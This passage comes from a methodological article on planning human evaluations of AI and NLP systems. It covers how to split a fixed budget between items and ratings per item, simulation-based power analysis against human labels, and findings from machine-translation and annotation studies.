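| True difference is 0.08 | 61% | 61% |

The plan with 50 raters is vulnerable to a large rater variance, which the pilot estimated least precisely. The plan with 100 raters is less vulnerable and uses 1,400 ratings instead of 2,550, so it is the better choice unless recruitment is expensive.

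Candel and van Breukelen formalise this kind of check as a *maximin* design. The planner sets a plausible range for each unknown variance, finds the worst case for every design the budget allows, and picks the design whose worst case is best. More variance means less power, so the worst case is the top of every range. A study that has 80% power there has at least 80% for all other values in the ranges. They acknowledge that this can mean budgeting for an unlikely scenario. In the running example, allowing for all three variances to double requires twice as many raters.

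### Why some items still need several ratings

With one rating per item, the average difference between systems is still correct, but an evaluator can't tell whether people disagree about the same output, and each item's score is very noisy. In Müller and colleagues' study of movie-recommendation dialogues, the estimated reliability of accuracy ratings was 0.30 for one rater and 0.69 for an average of about five. For ratings of how human the recommender seemed, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.41. Müller and colleagues advise against relying on single ratings. That is good advice for scoring dialogues, but an evaluator can still use one rating per item to compare two systems' averages.

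Overlapping ratings also help to identify careless raters. If someone's scores look odd and nobody else judged the same items, the items themselves may be odd. Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability, as *STABLEVAL* (2026) does when ranking AI agents, work best when annotators share items. Careless raters who answer at random pull the average difference towards zero. If 10% of raters do this, a true difference of 0.10 shrinks to 0.09, and the study needs about 23% more ratings to detect it.

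A small overlap is enough for these purposes. In the study with 981 items, the evaluator could collect five ratings on 50 of them and one on the rest, which adds 200 ratings. The analyst should average the ratings within each item first, so that those 50 items don't count five times. Control items add even less work. Müller and colleagues gave each worker ten dialogues, one of them deliberately poor, and two questions that told the worker which answer to choose. They discarded 7 of 124 submissions based on these checks and a minimum completion time.

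### Evidence from machine translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these choices on real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 English documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese, and a formula turned the errors into scores. For each document, three raters from a pool of seven for German or six for Chinese judged all the translations. The researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings.

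The *stable ranking probability* measures how often two studies of the same design agree. It is the share of ordered pairs of studies that pass this test: every system rated significantly better than another in the first study must also rank above it in the second, though the second difference needn't be significant. A pair passes automatically if the first study finds no significant differences, so a weak design can score well.

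Stability improved most when the same rater judged every system's translation of a document. For German, it roughly doubled compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues also tried giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents. This removes the effect of a rater's general severity but not the effect of their reaction to a particular document, and it generally helped less.

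One rating per document was consistently more stable than two ratings on half as many documents, as the variance formula predicts. The single-rated studies probably also found more significant differences, which gave them more chances to fail, so the measure may understate the advantage. Riley and colleagues caution that their findings from experts may not carry over to other raters, but Steen and Markert had already reached the same conclusion with crowd workers.

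Dividing the work equally among raters made the German rankings more stable but the Chinese rankings less stable. Pairs of Chinese raters agreed more than pairs of German raters on the overall ranking of systems (a correlation of 0.85 against 0.69), but less on individual documents (0.29 against 0.40). Riley and colleagues think that letting one person do most of the work avoided some of the noise from this disagreement on documents. They still recommend equal workloads, together with clear guidelines and training, but the results for only one of the two language pairs support equal workloads.

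*Z-score normalisation* subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores and divides by their standard deviation. It gave the most stable rankings of the four options tested, but the gain was often small when the same person rated every system. It helped much more when the assignment of raters was unrestricted, so it is mainly useful for poorly designed studies.

All the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven people, so any leaning those people shared would appear in every study and make the rankings look stable. The results therefore don't show how stable the rankings would be with new raters, and a stable ranking can still be wrong.

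*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) adopted the assignment rule. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters should also see several translations side by side. Professional translators scored ten Japanese translations of each document on a scale from 0 to 100. In every condition, the same person judged all ten translations of a document, seeing between one and four per screen.

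Showing three at a time cut the average time per passage by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. If the ratings were equally noisy, the same budget would buy 45% more of them and reduce the standard error by about 17%. The average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, but the stability of the ranking barely changed (0.802 to 0.813). Raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly.

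*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) measured how many people and items a stable ranking needs when listeners compare synthetic voices in Indian languages. Rankings typically correlated at least 0.95 with the full leaderboard once 100 to 200 people had taken part. With 200 people, reaching that correlation took about 500 sentences for three systems and 1,000 for five or seven. These figures are probably somewhat low for a new study, because the full leaderboard includes the ratings in each subset. They are also for ranking several systems, and comparing two systems as close as those in the running example could take more people or sentences.

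## Set the numbers when systems are scored against human labels

When raters score the outputs and the evaluator compares average scores, new items usually help more than extra ratings of the same items. This does not always hold when human labels are the reference and a metric measures how far each system's outputs are from them. Most such metrics have no simple variance formula, so evaluators use simulation to choose the numbers of items and ratings.

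### How planning by simulation works

The number of labels a comparison needs depends on how the raters and both systems will answer, which nobody knows before the study. With Wein and colleagues' simulator, a planner can generate all three sets of answers. *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, a 2023 workshop paper, used it to compare two hypothetical models and concluded that evaluators need more raters than usual when the models perform similarly. That work relied on invented data. Homan and colleagues then fitted the simulator to real labels:

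1. Fit a statistical model to an existing set of human labels.
2. Draw N new items from the model, with K human labels for each.
3. Draw K responses per item for system A from the same distribution as the human labels. A is therefore an ideal system.
4. Draw K responses for system B from a distribution that is worse by a controlled amount, the perturbation.
5. Compute the p-value, repeat for many values of N and K, and record the smallest total (N × K) at which it falls below 0.05.

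The p-value here is the expected p-value described earlier, so the threshold corresponds to about 75% power in a one-sided test.

For continuous scores, the perturbation is the largest random shift, up or down, in B's mean on an item.

Categories such as "employed" and "unemployed" have no mean to shift. For these, Pandita and colleagues' *Forest vs Tree* uses a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, write out the steps. In this example there are two labels and the perturbation is 0.3:

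1. Draw the item's true shares from the fitted Dirichlet distribution, say 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic".
2. Draw a set of noise shares from a second Dirichlet distribution, say 20% and 80%.
3. Mix them to get B's shares. B answers "toxic" 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55% of the time.
4. Draw K human labels and K responses from A using the 70/30 shares, and K responses from B using the 55/45 shares.
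5. For the null scores, toss a coin for every response from either system to decide whether it comes from A's shares or B's. Both mock systems then answer "toxic" 62.5% of the time on average.
6. Repeat for all N items, compute the metric, and compare many real scores with many null scores.

B's shares can therefore be wrong by less than the perturbation. With a perturbation of 0.3, they are wrong by 0.15 in this example and by almost nothing on an item where the noise happens to resemble the true shares.

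### Continuous scores: from 200 ratings to 10,000

Homan and colleagues fitted the simulator to seven datasets. Most contain labels for offensive or abusive language, and one contains Amazon product reviews. The table shows the smallest total that reached p < 0.05 with mean absolute error as the metric.

| Dataset | Perturbation 0.2 | Items × K at 0.2 | Perturbation 0.1 | Perturbation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
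| Measuring Hate Speech | 200 | 200 × 1 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Toxicity | 500 | 10 × 50 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Amazon | 1,000 | 10 × 100 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| ConvAbuse | 2,000 | 40 × 50 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| MultiDomain | 2,500 | 50 × 50 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| ArMIS | 4,000 | 40 × 100 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| HS-Brexit | 10,000 | 100 × 100 | 100,000 | Not reached |

At a perturbation of 0.2, the required total varies fiftyfold between datasets, so a planner can't reuse a total from another task. Differences in rater agreement explain part of this variation. If the fitted curves stop at zero, labels on the same item have an average standard deviation of about 0.06 in Measuring Hate Speech and 0.23 in HS-Brexit. But Amazon has a higher figure, 0.32, and needs only a tenth as many ratings as HS-Brexit. HS-Brexit may need more ratings because most of its item averages are close to zero, which leaves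 little room for B to be too low.

Roitero, La Barbera and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Crowd Workers Do I Need?*, reached a similar conclusion about people who judge whether search results are relevant. The number of workers needed depended on the topic and on how much the workers agreed, but very little on the rating scale.

Two of the seven datasets have fewer labels than they would need even at a perturbation of 0.2. HS-Brexit has 6,720 labels (1,120 tweets with six each), and ArMIS has 2,892 (964 tweets with three each).

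The smallest perturbation, 0.05, is the most realistic for close competitors. At that level, B's mean on an item is off by an average of 0.025, or 0.1 points on a 5-point scale. Detecting that takes at least 10,000 ratings on every dataset.

Homan and colleagues also report that with 1,000 items, mean absolute error needs at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. Their tables include designs with fewer ratings, such as 100 items with 100 ratings each (10,000 in total) for the toxicity data at a perturbation of 0.05. At a perturbation of 0.1, the best number of ratings per item (K) for mean absolute error was 100 on six of the seven datasets. That is the largest K in the tables, so the true optimum could be higher.

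The tables in Homan and colleagues' paper support only a weaker version of their claim that the wins metric, another of their main metrics, benefits from more items and fewer ratings per item. At a perturbation of 0.2, the best number of ratings per item (K) was lower for wins than for mean absolute error on five datasets and equal on two. At 0.1, the best K for wins was still 100 on six of the seven. Wins needed two to four times as many ratings as mean absolute error on every dataset except Measuring Hate Speech, where 200 ratings were enough for both.

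### The comparison with standard tests

Homan and colleagues' resampling method reached 90% power with less data than a paired permutation test, Welch's *t*-test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. In two comparisons they fixed K at 5 or 10 and increased the number of items, N, and in the third they fixed N at 1,000 and increased K. Each power estimate came from 1,000 simulated studies with 10,000 resamples each. The standard tests used only the two systems' errors on each item, computed from the item averages.

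Welch's test is a weak baseline because it ignores that both systems answered the same items. The paired permutation test is a fairer comparison, but the missing false-positive rates discussed earlier make even that result hard to interpret. A total calculated with one test may be too small for another, so an evaluator who plans to use a paired permutation test should simulate that test when calculating the total.

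### Categories: the metric decides

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues tried nine totals from 100 to 50,000 labels and values of K from 1 to 500. They fitted the model to five sets of real labels. Two of these, JobsQ1 and JobsQ3, are answers to different questions about the same 2,000 job-related tweets. The table shows the smallest total that reached significance at a perturbation of 0.3 and the best split of that total. The split is written as items × labels per item, with items rounded down.

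| Dataset (possible labels) | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 2,500 (2,500 × 1) | 1,000 (8 × 120) | 2,500 (2,500 × 1) | 1,000 (5 × 200) |
| DICES (3) | 1,000 (1,000 × 1) | 500 (6 × 80) | 1,000 (50 × 20) | 1,000 (3 × 300) |
| D3code (2) | 2,500 (1,250 × 2) | 1,000 (7 × 140) | 2,500 (41 × 60) | 1,000 (10 × 100) |
| JobsQ1 (5) | 250 (250 × 1) | 250 (6 × 40) | 250 (250 × 1) | 250 (250 × 1) |
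| JobsQ3 (12) | 500 (5 × 100) | 250 (1 × 240) | 500 (6 × 80) | 500 (1 × 500) |

On every dataset, at least one metric reaches significance with 1,000 labels or fewer. Accuracy does best with one or two labels per item on four of the five datasets. The exception is JobsQ3, which has 12 possible labels, and one person's choice among that many is a poor guide to which label most people would choose. Total variation does best with 40 to 240 labels per item. In invented datasets where one label was more common than the rest, the best number of labels per item for accuracy rose from 1 with two possible labels to 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

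The label totals are rough because the tested values were widely spaced. On the toxicity data, the difference in accuracy was not significant with 1,000 labels but was with 2,500 (p = 0.012). Under a normal approximation, about 1,300 would have been enough.

They also depend on how the simulator generates labels. In their later paper on modelling annotators, Pandita and colleagues resampled the actual labels instead of drawing from a fitted Dirichlet distribution. At the same perturbation, and before they tracked raters across items, the results for accuracy were:

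| Dataset | Fitted model | Resampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 1) |
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 5,000 (K = 40) |
| D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 10,000 (K = 100) |

The total fell fivefold on one dataset and rose four- or fivefold on the others. For KL divergence on the toxicity data, the best K fell from 200 to 1. The two simulations also worsen B in different ways, so the choice of model may not explain the whole change. A planner should assume that a simulated total could be several times too high or too low. Tracking the raters can increase the total further, as described earlier.

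### Why accuracy prefers items

*Forest vs Tree* reports how often A scored better than B in another set of simulations, which use the toxicity model with 2,500 labels.

| K | Items | A better on accuracy | A better on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
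| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

(The chart's panels give the perturbation as 0.01 and its caption gives 0.2. Judging by the accuracy results at 0.3, it was probably about 0.1.)

Pandita and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to how majorities form. B's most likely answer usually matches the raters' most likely answer, even after the perturbation. With many responses per item, B's majority settles on that answer, so B's score catches up with A's. Ties probably account for much of the fall too, since two systems often get the same number right out of ten.

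On total variation, labeling ten items 250 times each did barely better than labeling 2,500 items once each. The usual five labels per item did worse than one label per item on both metrics.

### Why distances need more labels per item

As shown earlier, a distance metric understates the difference between the systems when K is small, but the expected difference in average ratings does not depend on K.

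Suppose B's responses are too high by a small amount *s* on every item, and ratings on an item have a standard deviation of σ. When *s* is small compared with the noise, the visible gap in mean absolute error is approximately

0.4 × *s*²/(σ√(2/K))

The gap grows with the square root of K, the number of ratings per item. If the total number of ratings is fixed, the standard error hardly changes, because the greater precision of each item offsets the smaller number of items. Going from one rating per item to four therefore doubles the gap relative to its standard error. Once the gap approaches *s*, extra ratings per item stop helping.

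The formula also suggests why small differences require so many ratings. Halving *s* cuts the visible gap to a quarter, which requires up to 16 times as many ratings at the same K, whereas halving a difference in average ratings requires four times as many. In Homan and colleagues' table, going from a perturbation of 0.2 to 0.1 multiplied the total by between 4 and 20, although the coarse grid makes these ratios approximate.

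With very few labels, a distance metric can even favour the wrong system. Suppose 70% of people would call each comment toxic. System A answers "toxic" 70% of the time, and system B always answers "toxic". With K human labels and K responses from each system, the average total variation distances are:

| K | A | B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | B |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | B |
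| 3 | 0.28 | 0.30 | A |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.30 | A |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.30 | A |

With one label per item, total variation is the rate of mismatches, which a system minimises by always choosing the most popular label. The simulations can't show this problem because their system B is a noisier version of A, never a more confident one. This is a good reason to distrust the 86% for total variation at K = 1.

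Squared distance avoids the problem if the evaluator knows each system's shares precisely, either from many responses or from the probabilities that the system assigns to each label. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of A's and B's answers that are "toxic", and *g* the share among the human labels on that item. The difference between the squared distances is

(*b* − *g*)² − (*a* − *g*)² = *b*² − *a*² − 2*g*(*b* − *a*)

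This formula uses only the plain average of the human labels, *g*, so the result for average ratings applies again, and one label per item is best if items are free. In the example, the expected squared distances at K = 1 are 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B, so A correctly ranks first. When raters disagree, many labels per item are needed only for metrics such as total variation and mean absolute error.

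### Some of the best designs have only one item

Half of the 20 designs in the table for *Forest vs Tree* have fewer than ten items, including all five for total variation. The JobsQ3 designs have only one item each, with 240 labels for total variation and 500 for KL divergence.

In the simulator, any single tweet with enough labels is sufficient because A is at least as close as B to the raters on every tweet. A real study with one tweet contains no information about how the systems compare on other tweets.

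In a paired permutation test with five items, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Five of the 20 designs have five items or fewer, so this test could never give them a significant result at the 0.05 level.

In real comparisons, each system also does better than the other on some items. To see how this affects the best K, suppose one system matches the raters' true average on each item and the other is off by a fixed amount. In every column below, A's error is 0.05 smaller on average, ratings on an item have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the study has 1,000 human ratings and 1,000 responses from each system. The cells show the expected difference divided by its standard error. A value of 2.8 gives 80% power.

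| K | Items | A better on every item | A better on 75% | A better on 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

(The losing system is off by 0.05 in the first of these three cases, 0.10 in the second and 0.25 in the third, which keeps the average difference at 0.05.)

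Collecting 100 ratings per item is the best choice in the table if A is better on every item, but the worst if A is better on 60% of items. In the second case, reaching 80% power would take about 19,000 ratings at K = 100 and about 1,700 at K = 3. A planner who doesn't know which case applies could choose K = 10, which has the best worst case of the five values of K. This is close to Korn and Welty's advice to use more than ten raters per item, but for a different reason.

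Sampling the systems more often helps even more than changing K. In the simulations, each system gives as many responses as there are human labels, although responses usually cost far less than labels. If the evaluator samples both systems so often that their averages are almost exact, one human rating on each of 1,000 items gives a ratio of 3.3 in all three cases. This calculation assumes ratings are spread symmetrically around each item's average. Yes-or-no labels often aren't, and the evaluator should then use squared distance.

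### The case for the method and its stated limits

Korn and Welty argue that evaluators can get highly reproducible results from around 1,000 labels if they choose the right split for their metric, and that a poor split can give unreliable conclusions even with more labels. The simulations support the warning about poor splits. The figure of 1,000 is less general, because it comes from a perturbation of 0.3 and from whichever metric needed the fewest labels. Accuracy needed 2,500 on two of the five datasets, and the fact that total variation needed fewer labels doesn't help an evaluator who cares about accuracy.

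The method's main advantage is that a planner can test a design before paying for new labels, even for metrics that have no power formula. The code is open source.

Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one way of making B worse and did not model systems that output probabilities instead of single labels. They also have not checked their recommendations against newly collected data, because that would require several datasets with more labels than necessary, which their lab could not afford. In July 2026, Pandita and Homan still listed this check as future work.

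Homan and colleagues assume that labels on different items are independent, and they chose the shape of their fitted distributions by eye. They add that a significance test accounts only for sampling error, so it can't correct for unrepresentative items or raters.

Another weakness is that the fitted models extrapolate far beyond the data. ArMIS has three labels per tweet and the Jobs data have five, yet the simulations go up to 100 and 500 labels per item. Three labels give a very noisy estimate of how much people disagree about a tweet, and fitting a curve to these estimates makes tweets look more different from one another than they are.

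Existing labels would be enough for a partial check. DICES has 123 labels on each of 350 conversations. Researchers could run two real systems on those conversations, draw many small studies with different splits between the number of conversations and the number of labels per conversation, and count how often each split gives the same winner as the full dataset.

### A procedure for planning

1. *Choose the metric and the smallest difference that matters.* The metric should fit the intended use. Express the difference in the metric's own units at a very large K, where chance no longer hides any of it, and adjust the perturbation until the simulator produces that difference.

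2. *Collect a pilot.* Several raters should label the same items, because one label per item contains no information about disagreement. Fit the simulator to these labels, then check that it reproduces features of the pilot that matter, such as the share of items on which everyone agrees. If two plausible models give very different totals, plan for the larger one.

3. *Let B win on some items.* Run both systems on the pilot items, estimate how often each is closer to the raters, and perturb both systems in the simulator to match. For example, suppose the maximum shift is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. B is then closer on a third of items, and A's average error is 0.05 smaller. With no shift for A and a maximum of 0.1 for B, the average difference is the same but B never wins. Even with unlimited labels per item, 80% power takes about 34 items in the first case and only 3 in the second.

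4. *Simulate the planned analysis.* For each N and K, generate at least 1,000 studies, run the test that the real study will use, and count the share with a significant result in A's favour. With 1,000 studies, an estimate of 80% power has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the same people will label many items, the simulation must include their individual tendencies. A second run with equal perturbations for A and B gives the false-positive rate.

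5. *Set a minimum number of items.* *AltRA-Test* recommends at least 100 for its own test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. Across 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 items had usually already passed with about 100. That test answers a different question, but 100 is also a reasonable minimum for coverage. If 5% of users' prompts are of a particular kind, a random sample of eight items misses that kind 66% of the time, a sample of 50 misses it 8% of the time, and a sample of 100 misses it less than 1% of the time.

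6. *Check nearby values of K.* The lowest p-value on a grid may be only slightly lower than its neighbours. If K = 10 and K = 20 give similar power for the same cost, choose K = 10, because it covers twice as many items. Repeat the check with a smaller difference and with B winning more often, and avoid any design whose power collapses.
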